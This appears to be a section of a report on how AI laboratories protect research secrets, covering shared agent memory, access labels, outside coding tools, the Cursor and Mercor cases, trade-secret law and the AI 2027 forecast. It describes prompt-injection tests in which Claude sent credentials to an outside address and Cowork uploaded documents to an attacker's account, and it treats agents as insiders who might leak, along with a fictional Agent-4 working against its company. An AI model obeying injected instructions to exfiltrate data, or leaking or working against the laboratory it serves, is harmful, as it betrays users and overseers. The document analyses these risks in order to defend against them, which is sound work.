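Shared memory can expose a researcher's plans as well as her results. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an agent that helps a research group with crystallography. The agent saves one scientist's preferred methods in notes that it uses in sessions with everyone in the group. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent may reveal the scientist's unpublished plans. The agent saves whatever improves its work, and nothing in its design separates useful notes from confidential ones.

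Attaching an access rule to each note helps only if the search software enforces it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested one system with 164 searches that should have returned nothing. About 44% of them exposed notes from outside the searcher's permitted area. The system also failed to return the right notes in four of 28 permitted searches.

Separate memories for each user would prevent such leaks but lose much of the benefit of sharing. In a test with a medical-records agent, *SAFE-Mem* (2026) found that complete separation removed 71.4% of the memories that would have helped with legitimate questions. The paper's own method removed only 2.0%. It let users share memories but stopped an attacker's entries from authorising actions on another patient's records. Users can still read one another's notes, so the method protects against sabotage more than disclosure,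 and a laboratory can't use it for notes that are themselves secret.

Hiding the sensitive part of a note doesn't always protect it. *GateMem* (2026) includes cases in which an agent gave a redacted answer that still confirmed the protected fact, and others in which it reconstructed deleted information from older records. Labels can also disappear when an agent condenses several notes into one. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) cites research showing that condensing notes can erase the record of whose authority a memory came from. Having the storage software combine the labels is safer than relying on the model to copy them.

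Messages between agents need labels for the same reason. If the training team's agent answers a question from the data team's agent, the answer should carry the training label, and so should the receiving agent's later work. An agent that reads every channel would collect labels from all of them. Anthropic ran into a related problem when its staff discussed a working malicious prompt on Slack and someone noticed that internal agents read Slack too. The staff added a distinctive string to the discussion so they would know if an agent picked up the prompt.

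Answers saved from old sessions can also reveal secrets to the wrong person. A system may reuse an answer to avoid computing it again, but an answer prepared for Tom may contain things Ruth isn't allowed to see, so the system would have to check the answer's label against her clearance first. The system also has to know who is asking. In *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026), no agent retrieved another agent's private memories in 450 trials. But if an agent registered its session under someone else's name, the system would apply the wrong person's access rules. The researchers did not test whether an agent could do this.

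Under Silverlock's session rule, once a task has read protected data, nobody can lift its restrictions before it ends. Anyone who needs the lost abilities must start a new task in a fresh environment. Protected material passed to the new task keeps its classification unless an authorized person approves a lower one.

### How much access a useful agent needs

All these restrictions would slow agents down, and the laboratories are instead giving agents more access. Anthropic says that in 2025 it would have refused to give Claude enough access to bring down an internal service. By May 2026 it was routinely granting such access, and the company says its developers are more productive as a result. It argues that as agents become more capable, the benefits lost by not using them grow until they outweigh much of the risk, provided that something limits the damage agents can do.

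This is a serious argument, but Anthropic doesn't measure how much of the gain comes from broad access. A fair test would give the same agent broad access for some tasks and narrow access for others. Without such a test, it is hard to separate the benefit of broad access from the benefit of a better model.

"Broad access" also covers both the power to act and permission to read. An agent can edit code, restart machines and launch forty experiments without reading every team's results. Clinton reports that, as of July 2026, an internal Claude agent wrote more than half of the code that Anthropic staff submitted for review. It worked on temporary machines without access to production keys, and a person reviewed the code before it was used. So an agent can do a great deal of useful work without the company's most sensitive credentials, though it presumably still reads much of the code.

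Anthropic's own security failures support restricting what agents can read. In a test in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into running a prompt that told Claude to send a file of cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's safeguards had little to detect because the instruction came from its own user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on outgoing traffic and on Claude's file access would have prevented the theft, and the limit on file access is a need-to-know rule.

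Limits on outgoing traffic can fail when they check only the address. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, was allowed to contact Anthropic's own servers because it needs them to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make it upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic now blocks requests that use someone else's key. A laboratory that lets its agents post anywhere on internal Slack would face a similar problem, since different channels have different readers. Checking labels for each channel would address this.

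Narrow reading rights probably do the most harm to research when an agent could have connected two teams' results. An agent with access to both compartments might discover that the data team's odd result explains the training team's failed runs, which two agents with separate access might never notice. A laboratory could let one agent read both compartments and restrict its reports to the few people cleared for both, who would then have to read them and decide what each team may know.

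Silverlock also suggests giving an agent more freedom at first and restricting it later. The agent could search the web until it tried to open a protected file. The system would then cut off outside destinations before showing it the contents. This would have prevented the three revealing searches about four-bit training if the agent had learned of the problem from a protected log. But the agent would have had to finish its web research before reading the log, when it didn't yet know what to search for.

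## OpenAI, Cursor and the use of a rival's AI tools

Labels and access lists protect files on a laboratory's own machines. When a researcher uses a coding tool that runs on other companies' servers, her text leaves those machines, and what happens to it depends largely on contracts. Those contracts matter more if the tool's supplier also builds competing models or if a competitor buys it.

### How the dispute over Cursor began and ended

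Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and its users can choose between models from several companies. SpaceX became a rival of OpenAI in February 2026, when it merged with xAI, the company behind the Grok models. In late April, it tentatively agreed to join with Cursor. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. It completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's developer, Anysphere, on 14 August.

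Cursor was helping to build a rival model before the sale closed. SpaceX said in June that it had been training a model jointly with Cursor for several months. In July it released Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes as "trained alongside Cursor". SpaceX didn't say in its June statement what data the two companies used.

On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It gives two reasons: Twitter, now part of SpaceX, broke a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

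Musk's testimony seems to have been narrower than that summary. The newsletter Awesome Agents' *Musk Admits Grok Used OpenAI Models* reports that he said xAI "partly" used OpenAI's models to help train Grok. This is distillation, which providers try to prevent by hiding their models' reasoning. The conclusion that it broke the terms of service is OpenAI's, though it is a natural one if those terms forbid training a competitor.

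OpenAI could cancel its contract with Cursor only within a limited period after Cursor changed owners, so it could have lost that right by waiting to see how SpaceX behaved. It was also about to release Astra, a model with much stronger hacking abilities, and said this gave it a new level of accountability for how customers used its technology. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided, but no new models during that time.

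Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Customers could have kept using those models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or using Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated reason, because Cursor has to receive a model's answer to display it, whoever pays for it. The cutoff would have ended a large contract with SpaceX without keeping OpenAI's outputs out of SpaceX's software.

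OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended that access without setting a new end date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December it announced a new agreement, two days after SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build. The editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

*OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributes the change to technical progress by the two companies' teams. The agreement adds stronger protections for OpenAI's models and their outputs, but neither company has explained them. The protections might limit what the editor stores, or help OpenAI detect someone collecting answers in bulk. Money may also have mattered. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data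 centres to OpenAI, but nothing confirms either. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* notes that the financial terms are secret.

OpenAI was worried about what SpaceX would do with the models' answers. A laboratory whose researchers use Cursor has more reason to worry about their questions and code, which SpaceX's software also handles. OpenAI's statement doesn't accuse Cursor of misusing customers' code.

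### Anthropic's withdrawal of access in 2025

Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, reports a case from a year earlier in which the customer was a rival laboratory. Anthropic announced on 1 August 2025 that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Its spokesman, Christopher Nulty, said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, which he called a direct violation of the terms of service.

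OpenAI replied that it had used the access for benchmarking, which is standard in the industry, and to improve safety. Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, called the decision disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through developer access. This would have made it easier to run large numbers of tests.

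The two companies were partly talking about different things. Comparing Claude's answers with those of an unreleased model is benchmarking, while having Claude write code for that model's software is development. Anthropic's terms at the time, quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude*, barred customers from using Claude to develop "a competing product or service" or to train rival models. Read literally, those terms cover nearly any engineering work at OpenAI, even if none of Claude's answers were used to train GPT-5. OpenAI describes its own terms as similar to xAI's, so a researcher who tries a competitor's assistant at work may well be breaking a contract, whichever assistant she picks.

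In Nulty's statement, Anthropic also publicly disclosed that engineers at OpenAI, its competitor, were using Claude Code in the weeks before a major release, even though they had their own company's models. Anthropic didn't explain how it knew. It may not have read any prompts, since the account names and request times could have been enough.

### What a code assistant sends out

Suppose an engineer at a laboratory asks an outside AI assistant why a training run became unstable after 40,000 steps. Her question already contains a fact about an unpublished experiment. Her code editor then adds the file she has open to the question, because the model can't diagnose the problem without the run's settings, which are in that file.

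The editor then searches the repository for related code and adds several passages, and the engineer may not know which ones. Some editors speed up these searches by keeping an index of the whole repository. If the index is on the editor company's servers, that company holds information about files she never opened.

Next the model sends a request to run a command that prints the last few hundred lines of the training log. The output goes back to the model and includes the names of machines, the number of chips and the results at each step. The model suggests halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. The engineer types, "No, we tried that in June. It only works if you also change the data order." This reply may be the most valuable text in the session, because it contains both a failed approach and the remedy. A supplier that saved only the finished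 code would miss it.

Most models don't keep a conversation between requests, so the software normally resends the earlier text with each one. If the session takes 20 requests, the settings file may leave the laboratory 20 times.

| Company | What it can receive | What the laboratory may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Editor developer | Prompts, code passages, answers, and which suggestions the engineer accepts | A new owner may inherit the records |
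| Model provider | Everything in the request to the model | It may be a direct competitor |
| Cloud host | Data stored or processed on its machines | It may develop models too |
| Subcontractors | Whatever the other companies send them for search, monitoring or support | The laboratory may have no contract with them |

How each company has set up its service determines what it can read. A cloud host might store only encrypted files, for instance, or rent out machines whose contents its staff can't inspect. But the same company can both host a laboratory's work and compete with it. Clubic repeats a report that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity. Anthropic therefore apparently depends on a company that makes Grok, although nothing in that report suggests SpaceX can see Anthropic's research.

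A supplier can learn a lot without reading any text. It usually records the account, time, model and length of each request so that it can bill customers and keep the service running. Suppose a laboratory's engineers normally send 2,000 requests a day in total. Then twelve of them start sending 400 each, or 4,800 a day, mostly at night and mostly about code for a chip the laboratory hasn't used before. The programming language alone may identify the chip. A competitor with these records could guess that a small team is moving a large training run to new hardware and has a deadline. If the requests stop after three weeks, it could guess that the team has finished or given up.

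Cursor's owner can learn about the model providers in a similar way. Truell could state OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic because Cursor measures it. SpaceX presumably now has the same figure for every company whose models Cursor offers, and perhaps also knows how often programmers reject each model's suggestions. That would help it decide which of its rivals' weaknesses to target with Grok.

### What the usual protections cover

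AI companies commonly promise business customers that they won't train models on customers' data. This guards against models memorizing the data, but it doesn't stop the company from storing the text, letting authorised staff read it during an investigation, or studying usage records. Some contracts also treat feedback differently from ordinary prompts, so an engineer who rates an answer may send the conversation under looser terms.

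A sale normally leaves existing contracts in force, so SpaceX couldn't have ignored Cursor's promises to its customers. But it could propose different terms for later work, and a laboratory that used the editor every day might find it hard to refuse. OpenAI had a clause that let it leave after a change of owner. Laboratories could ask for the same right when they buy tools, along with the deletion of stored code and indexes.

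Under zero data retention, the provider processes a request without saving its contents. This reduces what a thief, employee or new owner could later find. But providers often reserve exceptions for suspected abuse, legal duties and features that need storage, such as uploaded files. A customer studying how models behave when they hack, which is routine safety research, could be more likely than most to trigger the abuse exception. The agreement also covers only the company that signed it. If the model provider deletes everything but the code editor keeps its own history, the laboratory's code is still on an outside server.

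Courts can override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve outputs it would normally have deleted, an obligation that lasted until that September. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, which is a practical reason to prefer that arrangement to a promise to delete data after a month.

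A laboratory can also use a rival's model through its own account with a cloud company. Depending on the service, the model's developer may then receive none of the laboratory's prompts. The laboratory has to trust the cloud company instead, which may also be a rival, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop models. It still depends on the developer's permission, because the restriction on building competing products can also apply to use through a cloud service.

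A laboratory can run an open-weight model, or a strong model of its own, on its own machines. Nothing then goes to a supplier, as long as the editor doesn't send anything either. Most of the traffic described above stays inside the laboratory, although the problem of internal compartments remains. The difficulty is matching the quality of outside tools. OpenAI's staff had excellent models available in 2025 and apparently still wanted Claude Code.

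Finally, a laboratory can ban outside assistants, as RAND recommends for sensitive insights from its fourth level upwards and as Google largely does. A ban is easy to announce, but an engineer who thinks the permitted tool is much worse may paste code into a personal account at home, where the terms are usually weaker and the laboratory can't see what is shared. Approving an outside tool for work that isn't secret would probably reduce that temptation.

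The evidence in these disputes is mostly about customers, so it shows little about how often suppliers break their promises. Musk's testimony is the best-documented case, and it concerns a company using a supplier's outputs to train its own model. OpenAI disputed Anthropic's account of a violation, and OpenAI's fear about SpaceX was a prediction. None of the three cases involved evidence that an AI company had trained on a business customer's code after promising not to. This is only mildly reassuring, because a customer would have trouble noticing a breach. If a competitor's next model used a similar training schedule, that would be weak evidence of one, because two laboratories often find the same schedule independently.

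### The breach at Mercor

Data can be stolen from a supplier even if the supplier keeps all its promises. Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that in spring 2026 Mercor confirmed a security breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data.

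The attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. They used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions, which were available for about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Many companies install new versions of such libraries automatically, so a malicious version can reach them even if it is available only briefly. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

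Mercor's customers have to tell it things that a competitor would like to know, even though it isn't a coding assistant. Suppose a laboratory orders 5,000 chemistry problems and asks the experts to mark each solution step separately. The order reveals a weakness in the laboratory's current model, the skill it wants to teach next and something about how it will reward the model during training. The instructions to contractors can therefore be a research secret even if every chemistry problem is harmless.

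It is less clear whether the thieves obtained such instructions. *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic* (Alger, 2026) describes material on a leak site that allegedly came from Mercor, including Slack information, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The thieves reportedly took four terabytes, including source code and database records. Nolan treats as unconfirmed the claim that the material included customers' datasets and secret projects.

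The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) says that the attack exposed the training methods behind leading language models, which is more than Mercor confirmed. The laboratories still took the possibility seriously. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, and OpenAI investigated whether its proprietary training data had been exposed while continuing its projects.

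The harm to contractors is better documented than the harm to laboratories. Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits over material that included biometric data and computer screenshots, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Screenshots taken to check that a contractor was working might also show the laboratory's secret instructions, so the monitoring software could have made an extra copy of them, though none of the reports says that it did.

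### What disclosure to a supplier does to a trade secret

If a competitor obtains a method through a supplier, the laboratory may want to sue. US federal law protects information as a trade secret only if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily work it out by proper means.

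Sharing a secret doesn't automatically end its protection. Companies have always had to show confidential designs to manufacturers and consultants, and the law would be of little use if doing so destroyed their rights. Protection depends on the terms of the disclosure. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that an owner loses the property right by disclosing a secret to people who have no obligation to keep it confidential.

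A company that signs a confidentiality agreement can still lose protection for its secrets if it does not follow the agreement's terms. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), Convolve had revealed technical information to other companies under an agreement that required it to confirm in writing, after a meeting, that what it had said was confidential. It did not do so for some disclosures, and a federal appeals court ruled that those were not protected.

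Both decisions predate AI assistants, but it's fairly easy to see how a court might apply them. An engineer who enters a training recipe through a company account, under a contract that requires the provider to keep prompts confidential, is in much the same position as one who shows a drawing to a contractor. If she pastes the recipe into a free personal account whose terms let the provider train on prompts, a competitor the laboratory later sues will argue that the secret went to someone with no duty to protect it. The laboratory could answer that she broke a clear rule and that its measures were reasonable as a whole. That answer would be weaker if managers knew half the team did the same thing.

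A promise not to train on prompts is not quite the same as a duty of confidentiality, because the provider could still be free to share them with subcontractors on loose terms. A laboratory's lawyers would want the contract to cover storage, staff access, subcontractors and what happens if the provider is sold, and would want to confirm that it applies to the engineers' accounts. A code editor that sends requests to different models may put parts of the same session under different contracts.

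A laboratory that sent its most valuable method to a supplier it directly competes with might also have to explain in court why this was reasonable. It could point to the contract, and note that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have long stored confidential files for companies they compete with. The explanation would be easier if the laboratory had sent only routine code and kept the method on its own machines. Doing so would also produce records that help show where the secret had been.

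Trade-secret law protects usage patterns poorly. A provider can notice that a rival's engineers have suddenly become interested in a new chip without copying any document, perhaps only by looking at its own billing records. The rival laboratory might have a claim if the contract restricts how the provider uses those records. Otherwise its best protection is probably to reveal less to the provider, for example by routing requests through shared accounts that don't identify teams, although this makes it harder to find out later which engineer sent what.

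## The AI 2027 forecast and secrets held by fewer people

Nobody can delete what an engineer remembers when she moves to a competitor, even though a contract can oblige a supplier to delete a laboratory's files. If AI agents did most of the research, fewer people would need to know the results. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) explores this possibility through a month-by-month fictional scenario in which OpenBrain, the leading American AI company, automates its own research while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to catch up.

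### How many people would know

Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, supplied the security estimates in *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025). He counts a person as having "privileged access" if they are allowed to see more than a tenth of the 20 kilobytes (roughly 3,000 words) of secret information that were most useful in the past 30 days. He calls such a person compromised if they are leaking to the other side, as a spy or under coercion.

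| Date | People at OpenBrain with privileged access | Compromised people | Security level for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,000 | 5 | 1 |
| December 2025 | 1,500 | 10 | 2 |
| December 2026 | 2,000 | 20 | 2 |
| April 2027 | 300 | 3 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 200 | 1 | 3 |
| December 2027 | 100 | 0 | 5 |

The levels use RAND's five classes of attacker. To reach a level, a company needs a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding class from taking more than one kilobyte of the month's ten most important secrets. This is very strict, since one kilobyte is about 170 words. Dean says that stealing secrets takes about a million times less data than stealing weights, but his figures of 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month differ by a factor of two billion.

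In AI 2027, the group with access to OpenBrain's secrets doubles before it shrinks. The company keeps hiring through 2026 and cuts access only after China steals the weights of its Agent-2 model in early 2027. By then its agents can do enough of the research for the company to fire some people and shut others out. So if a real laboratory gave more people access in 2026, that wouldn't be evidence against the forecast.

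Theft continues in the scenario despite the restrictions. OpenBrain limits full knowledge of Agent-2 to a small group, but the group already includes Chinese spies. The thieves use an insider's administrator credentials to copy about 4% of the model from each of 25 servers in under two hours. The government then requires security clearances, but one spy, who isn't a Chinese national, gets through. Many of the secrets are simple enough to explain aloud, and the spy passes on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before wiretaps end the leak in August.

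These numbers rest on little evidence. Dean starts with 0.5% of insiders compromised, roughly the proportion of spies he gives for the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project, and raises it to 1% in 2026. He also polled about ten people at a security forecasting session. On average, they gave a 51% chance that 200 top researchers in a US government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the government selected them to avoid this. He also gives two slightly different dates for reaching the highest security level, December 2027 in his table and 2028 in his text.

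### What the authors have revised

Most of the revisions concern timing. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had meanwhile moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. Once AI reaches that level, a laboratory would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, so it could plausibly begin to cut access on the scale Dean describes.

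The February grading and the August update both change assumptions behind the count of people who hold the secrets, though neither discusses the count itself. The scenario had other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain, but its authors now think the top American laboratories are at most two months apart. If so, a stolen method would save a rival less time, though it might still change which company leads. The scenario also expected China to merge its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026, which doesn't appear to have happened.

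*AI 2027* predicted that OpenBrain would be secure against criminal gangs and insiders by mid-2026. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* expresses doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI are this secure, because they aren't yet secure against their own AI agents, although it says they may protect their weights better. Dean's table counts only compromised people, so it omits agents that leak secrets.

### The argument for a lockdown without automation

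Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted laboratories to restrict access to secrets long before AI agents could replace anyone. His *Situational Awareness* (2024) claims that thousands of people across the laboratories could see the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or compartments. He thought that only dozens of people at any one laboratory needed the main implementation details of each breakthrough. The laboratory could vet those people, separate them from other staff and monitor them closely.

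He considered this more urgent than protecting weights, because a stolen copy of GPT-4 would soon be out of date, while laboratories were already working out the methods for its successors. He estimated that having those methods was equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more computing power, and that US export controls on chips raised Chinese laboratories' costs only about threefold.

This valuation assumes that American laboratories would be years ahead if they kept their secrets. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cited a gap of about four months on one index of capabilities, but described this figure as possibly too low. The gap may be small because the secrets leaked, as Aschenbrenner could argue, or because Chinese researchers made the same discoveries or trained on American models' outputs. The size of the gap can't show which explanation is right.

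His best evidence that a lockdown can work comes from quantitative trading firms. Several people told him that an hour's conversation could give away their firm's whole advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a trading firm may notice a leak when a strategy stops making money, while a laboratory might see no sign of one.

Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows research. A laboratory that gives up 10% of its speed may lose to its competitors, but he thinks the country gains if every laboratory accepts the slowdown and keeps its lead. He therefore wanted the government involved. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists his prediction of a formal government project by 2027 or 2028 as still open.

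Automation could reduce the slowdown that compartments cause. Much of that slowdown comes from researchers waiting for information that other teams hold. If agents do most of the work inside each compartment, fewer people have to wait. This is roughly why Dean expects companies to restrict access so sharply in 2027 and not before.

### What departing staff can take

Two recent lawsuits illustrate the risk that would shrink if fewer people held secrets. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information to new jobs there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI hadn't alleged any misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes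 her observation that xAI had instead pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time.

xAI amended its complaint and lost again on 15 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains the reasoning: asking a new hire to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft. The judge thought a further attempt would be "futile", as The Next Web (2026) reports, and dismissed the case with prejudice, which bars xAI from bringing the same claims again.

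The ruling was about OpenAI's conduct, so it doesn't establish what the eight people took or remembered. But it suggests that a laboratory will struggle to hold a competitor responsible for what a new employee says about her last job. Limiting how many people know the method would help more than suing afterwards.

Apple's case against OpenAI concerns consumer hardware, so it is weaker evidence about research secrets. In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, two former Apple employees and a hardware company that OpenAI had bought, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. In August, Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. No court had tested these allegations at that stage.

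More such cases seem likely. *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (Schliep, 2026) reports attorneys' view that AI companies are turning to trade-secret suits partly because other intellectual property law gives their technology little protection. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, advises companies to watch valuable employees more closely when they sell shares or start interviewing elsewhere, and to check the security logs after those employees leave.

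Replacing a researcher with an AI agent removes one person whom a competitor could hire or a spy could draw into conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a brief conversation is enough to pass on some insights, and some of OpenBrain's staff share houses with people from other AI companies. An agent doesn't live with competitors' employees or interview for other jobs, and a laboratory can erase the agent's memory when a project ends.

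### A calculation with assumed figures

Suppose that each of *n* people who know a laboratory's secrets has an independent chance *p* of leaking in a given year. As with repeated attempts to extract text from a model, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1%, a laboratory with 1,000 such people has a 63% chance of at least one leak in a year. With 50 people, the chance is 5%. But if the agents' code, logs and reports are all kept in one central store with a 10% yearly chance of compromise, the chance of a leak with 50 people rises to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ × 0.9, or 14%. The store accounts for most of that risk, so removing all 50 people would only lower it to 10%.

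A break-in at the store may also reveal every secret at once. To account for this, suppose each of the 1,000 people knows 5% of the secrets, each of the 50 knows 20% because fewer people cover the same work, and the store contains all the secrets. The last column is the sum of each leak's probability times the share of secrets it would reveal, ignoring overlap between leaks.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Average share of secrets lost in a year |
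|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, no central store | 63% | 5% |
| 50 people, no central store | 5% | 1% |
| 50 people and a central store | 14% | 11% |
| 1,000 people and a central store | 67% | 15% |

On these figures, 50 people with a central store have far fewer leaks than 1,000 people without one, but lose more than twice as much on average. If the larger laboratory already has an equally complete and exposed store, it loses more on average instead. Real laboratories have shared repositories and chat systems, so the result depends heavily on how much agents add to them. An agent log that includes failed approaches and the reasons for dropping them could make the store considerably more valuable to a thief.

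Treating leaks as independent is a simplification. People who work together may leave together, as the eight xAI employees roughly did, and one phishing campaign can catch several colleagues. If leaks cluster while each person's average chance stays at 0.1%, fewer years have a leak, but those years are more likely to have several. Leaks from the people and from the store aren't independent either, because one of the 50 people may have the store's password.

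By the same formula, Dean's last row looks optimistic. If the risks are independent, a 51% chance of at least one compromised person among 200 implies a chance of about 0.36% for each person. That gives a 30% chance for 100 people, but the table has none. He expects superhuman AI surveillance to help close this gap, but no company can yet test whether it would.

The calculation also leaves out people who used to have access. In Dean's forecast, the number of people with access falls by 1,700 between December 2026 and April 2027. Some of those who lose it would probably be angry, and many would be looking for work at a competitor. Their knowledge would become outdated, and his measure covers only the past month's secrets, but a method for stabilising training runs may stay useful for much longer. Cutting access could therefore increase leaks for a while before it reduces them.

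### How a smaller group could be less safe

If fewer people held the secrets, attackers would concentrate on them. With the $10 million that RAND budgets for a routine state operation, an attacker could spend $10,000 on each of 1,000 people, or $200,000 on each of 50. The smaller group would be as likely to leak as the larger one if each person's yearly chance of leaking rose from 0.1% to about 2%. Nobody knows whether spending twenty times as much on each person would make an attacker twenty times as likely to succeed, though a determined government could also spend more in total.

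Some of the people who pose the greatest risk may not be researchers. An administrator of the agent platform might understand little of the science but be able to copy every log. In *AI 2027*, an insider's administrator credentials make the theft of Agent-2 possible. If a laboratory cut its research staff from 1,000 to 50 but kept 80 administrators with access to the research store, its exposure would fall by much less than its research headcount.

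The agents are insiders too. If each of 30,000 agents had a 0.001% chance of leaking in a year, a hundredth of the figure assumed for a person, the chance of at least one leak would be 26%. This calculation assumes that each agent's chance of leaking is independent of the others', which is an especially poor assumption here because many of the agents run on the same model. A trick or fault that makes one of them leak may make thousands leak.

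Giving fewer people access prevents leaks, but it also leaves fewer people who can notice that something is wrong. Suppose each person with access has an independent 1% chance of spotting and reporting a particular theft or act of misconduct. With 1,000 people, somebody almost certainly reports it. With 50, the chance that anyone does is about 39%.

A case at Google suggests why witnesses matter. According to an indictment that Aschenbrenner quotes, an engineer pasted source code into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his own account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Aschenbrenner thinks the engineer was caught only because he then aroused suspicion by founding start-ups in China. Better monitoring might have caught the copying, but someone still has to decide that an odd pattern deserves attention.

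People can also object to what their own employer does. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees sympathetic to AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers. Months later, the remaining safety researchers find evidence that Agent-4, which is in charge of the company's cybersecurity, is working against the company. The public learns of this only because someone leaks an internal memo to a newspaper. A lockdown strict enough to stop every spy might also have stopped the leak, and laws that protect whistleblowers do little if nobody who knows about the problem is willing to speak.

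The number of people who know the secrets can't fall to zero while people still direct the research, as OpenAI says its staff do. In the AI 2027 scenario, removing the humans would slow OpenBrain's research by 50% even in June 2027, when most of its employees can no longer contribute usefully. The people who remain choose between projects, so they need to know how several projects are going. Each is likely to understand more of the laboratory's secrets than a specialist did before, which is why the calculation gave each of the 50 people a larger share.

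### Evidence that would decide the question

Laboratories already have some of the records needed to test whether automation reduces the number of people with access to secrets. Each month, a laboratory could list its twenty most valuable recent insights and count how many people were allowed to open them, how many did, and how many administrators could have copied them. If those numbers fell as agents took on more of the work, automation would be shrinking the group as Dean expects. If only the number of researchers fell, the risk would mostly have moved to the people who run the systems.

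It would also help to know how secrets have leaked. A laboratory could record whether each suspected leak came through a current employee, a former one, an agent or a stolen password, and how much it revealed. These records would miss undetected leaks, so the laboratory could also plant a harmless fake method in two projects, one with a large team and one run mostly by agents, and give hired attackers the same budget and time to obtain it from each. The attackers' success rates would help replace the assumed 0.1% and 10%.

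The same exercise could test whether having fewer witnesses lets more attacks go unnoticed. If staff on the large team reported the attackers' approaches and nobody on the small team noticed the copied log, the laboratory would know it had to make up for the lost witnesses. It would have to repeat the test after each large cut in access, because 50 people who have just seen 950 colleagues lose access may be slower to report anything.

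## Outside scrutiny of research models used only inside laboratories

When a laboratory lets fewer of its own staff see its research, fewer people could report a problem. Outsiders could report some problems instead, but they would need information that a competitor would also want: what an internal model can do, what the laboratory lets it do and what it has already done.

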